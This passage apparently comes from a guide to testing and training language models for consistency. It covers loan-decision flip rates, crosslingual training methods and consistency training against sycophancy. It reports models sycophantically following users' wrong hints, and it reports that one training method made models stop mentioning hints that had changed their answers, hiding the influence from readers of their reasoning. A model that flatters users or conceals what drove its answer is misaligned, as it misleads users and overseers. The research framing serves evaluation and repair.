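Both models fail as loan officers because their flip rates, 40% for Model 1 and 8% for Model 2, are far above 1%. If the lender had to choose one, applicants with B names could reasonably disagree about which is better. Model 1 approves slightly more of them, 50% against 48%, but it rejects 20% of them because of their names, while Model 2 does this to 6%. By the standard in the table, Model 2 fails by less, though it clearly favors A names. Both would pass the four-fifths rule, since Model 2's approval rate for B names is 92% of its rate for A names.

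The models' ranking can change with the intended use. Suppose the same counts came from a test of open-ended help in which "yes" means a reply was good enough. Model 1's gap is 0, give or take 3.9 points, and Model 2's is 4, give or take 1.7. With a limit of 5 points, Model 1 passes, but Model 2 fails because its true gap could be as large as 5.7. With a limit of 2 points, Model 1 fails too, because 1,000 pairs are too few to show that its gap is within 2 points. Even with the 5-point limit, Model 1 would fail the second check if many of its 400 flips involved essential facts.

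If "yes" means refusing a harmful request, both models are unusable, because someone who tries both versions of each request can get Model 1 to answer 70% of the requests and Model 2 to answer 54%.

All of this assumes that neither model's answers vary at random. Suppose Model 1 has a floor of 39% and Model 2 a floor of 1%. The name then adds only 1 percentage point to Model 1's flip rate, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 points in the chance of approval. It adds 7 points to Model 2's flip rate, a typical shift of about 26 points. The lender should still reject both models for loan decisions, Model 1 mainly because its answers are close to random and Model 2 because its answers depend on the name.

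## Correcting a model that fails one standard

A common way to repair a biased classifier is to move one group's approval threshold until the groups' approval rates match. Model 1's rates already match, so this would leave its 400 flips in place. Lowering the threshold for B names would close Model 2's gap. It could also reduce the flips, unlike approving B-name applicants at random, if most of the extra approvals went to applicants whom Model 2 already approves under A names. But closing a gap can also reduce agreement, as the fairness instruction in *EQUITRIAGE* did for one model.

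The lender could instead force agreement by having Model 1 judge every application as if it had an A name. That removes all the flips, but it also applies the model's errors under A names to everyone. As before, suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. Model 1 used to reject 100 of them only under A names, and now it rejects them under any name. It also now approves 100 applicants who would default and who used to be rejected under B names. The model meets both standards perfectly, but it is still only 80% accurate.

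### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Forcing agreement can do more damage when the model is better under one condition than the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and Swahili, and a developer trains it to give the same answer in both languages. Before training, it gets 45 of the questions right only in English. Training corrects the Swahili answer on 10 of these, but on 15 others it changes the correct English answer to match the wrong Swahili one. All other answers stay the same.

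| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 35 | 45 |
| Right only in English | 45 | 20 |
| Right only in Swahili | 5 | 5 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 3 | 18 |
| Different wrong answers | 12 | 12 |
| Agreement | 38% | 63% |
| English accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Swahili accuracy | 40% | 50% |

The model now does better on both standards, since agreement has risen by 25 points and the accuracy gap has shrunk from 40 points to 15. But English speakers now get wrong answers to 15 more questions, and average accuracy has fallen from 60% to 57.5%.

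### Training for agreement across languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency using a round trip. A translator puts a prompt x into the other language, the model answers it there, and the translator brings the answer back. Let P be the probabilities of the model's direct answers and R the probabilities of the round-trip answers. The model is consistent on x if:

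D(P(· | x), R(· | x)^T) ≤ ε

D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ε is the tolerance. The same must hold for prompts that start in the other language. A round trip has three uncertain steps, so its answers are usually more spread out than direct ones. The exponent T corrects for this by sharpening or flattening R. Like Dwork and colleagues' condition, the definition constrains the probability of each answer, so a model that meets it can still change its answer at random.

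Liu and colleagues rejected a stricter rule that would require equal probabilities for an answer and its translation. Gemma 3 12B continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris." 89.9% of the time, but continues the German version the same way only 12.8% of the time. Differences in wording and in how a model splits text into tokens can produce such gaps even when the model has learned the fact in both languages.

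Their training method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), moves the model toward a combination of its original direct and round-trip answers:

new P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × R(y | x)^β

The weight β determines how strongly the other language affects the answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 90% in English and 40% in Swahili. If β is 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the correct option and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong one. After rescaling, the correct option has a probability of 86% in both languages.

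The more confident language determines the answer in both, which helps if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. Qwen2.5 14B's answers fit this pattern, with an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.41 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones. But a confident error in one language can also spread to the other. If the correct option has a probability of 60% in English and 10% in Swahili, its probability becomes 14% in both.

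DCO needs translated questions and candidate answers but no answer key. Liu and colleagues measured its effect with RankC, which compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages and gives the top ranks the most weight. RankC can therefore rise even if the model's first choices stay the same. When Liu and colleagues trained five models on exam questions in 12 languages, RankC rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English and by an average of 0.5 to 9.6 points in the other languages.

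The results were worse when they paired English with Swahili or Yoruba, the languages in which accuracy was lowest:

| Languages and weighting | Consistency before and after | Change in English accuracy | Change in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Swahili, equal weights | 49.4, 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English and Swahili, English held steady | 49.4, 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |
| English and Yoruba, equal weights | 45.7, 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
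| English and Yoruba, English held steady | 45.7, 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

Equal weights produced more consistency but less accuracy for both pairs. To hold English steady, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for English prompts and 10 for prompts in the other language. They also suggest counting how many answers change in each language. When they held English steady in the Swahili test, 19% of the English answers changed, compared with 54% of the Swahili ones. If many answers change in the language that was supposed to stay steady, the weights are probably wrong.

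*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCO with other methods on three models and three benchmarks. DCO raised consistency for every model on every benchmark. Training that treated the English answer as correct was less reliable, and on one benchmark it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's consistency by 7.9 points and its accuracy by 11.3. Three of the researchers had also helped develop DCO, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

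In one study, improvements in consistency carried over poorly to other tasks unless the answers had a similar format. This fits an earlier result, in which training on microeconomics questions raised consistency by about 11 points in other subjects of the same multiple-choice exam. Training a model on lettered options may therefore not make its written advice more consistent.

Qi and colleagues also tested questions whose answers depend on local culture, such as whether to tip in a restaurant. They found no systematic loss of accuracy when models chose from a list, but small losses in some open-ended answers, particularly outside English. Their prompts didn't name a country, so the models had to infer it from the language and context.

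### Training toward the most common answer

The correct answer to some questions depends on the user's background. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a British user who asks a model an everyday question about literature. The model answers Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. Since the user is the same person, the language shouldn't change the answer.

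Their method, C-3PO, prompts the model with each multiple-choice question in eight languages and takes the most common answer as the consensus, provided it appears in at least two languages and isn't tied with another. For each language, the method then builds a training pair of a preferred answer and a rejected one. The preferred answer is always the consensus. The rejected answer is the model's answer in that language if it was valid and differed from the consensus, and otherwise another option picked at random. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

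A consensus answer can have little support. If eight languages split 3, 2, 2 and 1 across four options, three languages decide the answer for all eight. Like majority voting over repeated runs, voting across languages also can't correct an error that most of the voters share. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an older method that also trained models toward the most common answer across languages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.2 points in English and by an average of 5 points in the other languages.

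To measure agreement, Resck and colleagues modified Fleiss's kappa so that every invalid answer counts as a category of its own and never matches anything. The formula for kappa stays the same, but expected agreement becomes:

P_e = Σ p_v² + m / (Nn)²

Here p_v is the share of all answers that choose valid option v, m is the number of invalid answers, N is the number of questions and n is the number of languages. The last term is tiny in a large test.

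Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two languages and chooses each of four options equally often. On 20 questions, one of its two answers is invalid. On the other 80, its answers match 60 times. Dropping the 20 incomplete pairs gives 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. Counting them as disagreements gives 60% agreement and a modified kappa of 0.50. Refusals, which Barmettler dropped from the referendum results, could be treated the same way as invalid answers. But two refusals would then count as a disagreement, so a tester who considers refusal a legitimate answer should put all refusals in one answer category.

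C-3PO raised the modified kappa from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. The 391 test items came from only 79 basic questions. When the models wrote their own answers, consistency also rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, but only 12 increases were statistically significant.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still give answers that don't suit the user, such as the typical American answer to a Mexican user in every language. For Llama, the share of answers that matched the assigned nationality fell from 49.9% to 43.1% after training, and its accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 69.8% to 62.0% for the countries covered in training. The other two models lost much less. A softer version of the training, which gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident and skips close votes, brought Llama's scores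 back up to 48.2% and 67.9%.

The consensus answers also leaned toward the United States. For Qwen, 10.2% of answers were American before training, compared with 14.3% of the consensus answers. The trained models didn't pick up this lean, since no country's share of their answers moved by more than 1.2 points. But the training questions didn't specify a nationality, so the method also teaches a single default answer where several may be reasonable. Resck and colleagues recommend such training only when the user's stated background determines which culture's answer to expect, and they advise checking the mix of countries before release.

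### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training can also reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two methods, using multiple-choice questions. Each question has a clean version and a second version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, records the model's answer to the clean version and trains the model to give that answer to the second version. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to have similar internal activations for both versions, over the text they share at the end.

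The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on new questions, and its accuracy on the same questions with no opinion added:

| Model | Avoided wrong answer: before, BCT, ACT | Accuracy: before, BCT, ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
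| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

Both methods worked well on the Gemma models. Gemini had less room to improve, and ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points with almost no gain. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

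These are rates, so they don't show how many answers flipped. The test also used only wrong suggestions, so it couldn't show what happens when the user is right.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested BCT, ACT and two other methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose questions that the models got wrong without a hint, then added a hint that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by similar amounts. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

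Whether this is a fault depends on what the hint contains. "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason, and a model that doesn't know the answer can hardly tell a good guess from a bad one, so by the item-level standard it should ignore both. Ignoring a sound argument would be a loss, but these hints contain no arguments, so they can't show whether the model does that.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT prevented less than a tenth of the errors that wrong hints caused. Chua and colleagues' original BCT recipe varies the hint's position, which may avoid some of this problem.

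A model that favors one letter can also appear to resist hints that name the other letters, much as Model 3 seems consistent because it rejects nearly everyone. After training with one of the other methods, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions when given no hint.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) samples many responses to each question with and without a hint, and trains the model to choose the suggested option equally often in both cases. If a model picks that option in 40% of responses with the hint and 5% without, training pushes the 40% rate toward 5%. Because the method matches rates on each question separately, opposite effects on different questions can't cancel out as they can in an overall average.

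The method leaves the rest of the response free to vary, which mattered because BCT made models less likely to mention the hint even when it had changed their answer. A reader of their reasoning would then be more likely to miss the hint's influence. Rate matching mostly avoided this, although GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the type of hint used in training less often. A matched pair reveals the influence whether or not the model mentions the hint.

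All these methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied BCT and ACT to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 points with ACT and 10 points with BCT, though the BCT increase could be due to chance. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models, which often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts. They also compared Llama models with and without instruction tuning. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in the models without instruction tuning and had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned ones. They recommend running safety tests before consistency training and repeating them afterward.

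### Retesting after a repair

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before training, set aside questions, cues and languages for the retest. Keep all versions of a question together, so that the model doesn't train on a translation of a test question.
2. Measure the aggregate gap, flip rate and instability floor before and after the repair.
3. Compare accuracy before and after under each condition. Count the questions that went from right to wrong as well as those that went from wrong to right. Also count the questions with the same wrong answer under every condition.
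4. Compare refusals and invalid answers under each condition, and keep them in the agreement figures.
5. Retest matched pairs whose answers should differ, such as questions about local law or from users with different stated nationalities. Agreement on these pairs shouldn't rise.
6. For sycophancy, test wrong hints, correct hints and sound arguments. Put them in several positions and include types that weren't in the training data. Check whether the model has started to favor one answer letter.
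7. Test another answer format. Someone who trained on multiple-choice questions should also test written answers.
8. Train a second copy on pairs of identical clean prompts, as Imran and colleagues did. If it changes as much as the repaired model, the consistency training didn't cause the change.
9. Test the exact version that users will get. When Gupta and colleagues merged their training changes into the models' lower-precision weights, the results of 48 out of 51 versions shifted by more than the tolerance they had set in advance.

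The developer should decide before training how much accuracy the model may lose under any one condition. With a limit of 2 points, the English and Swahili model in the example would fail because its English accuracy fell by 15 points.
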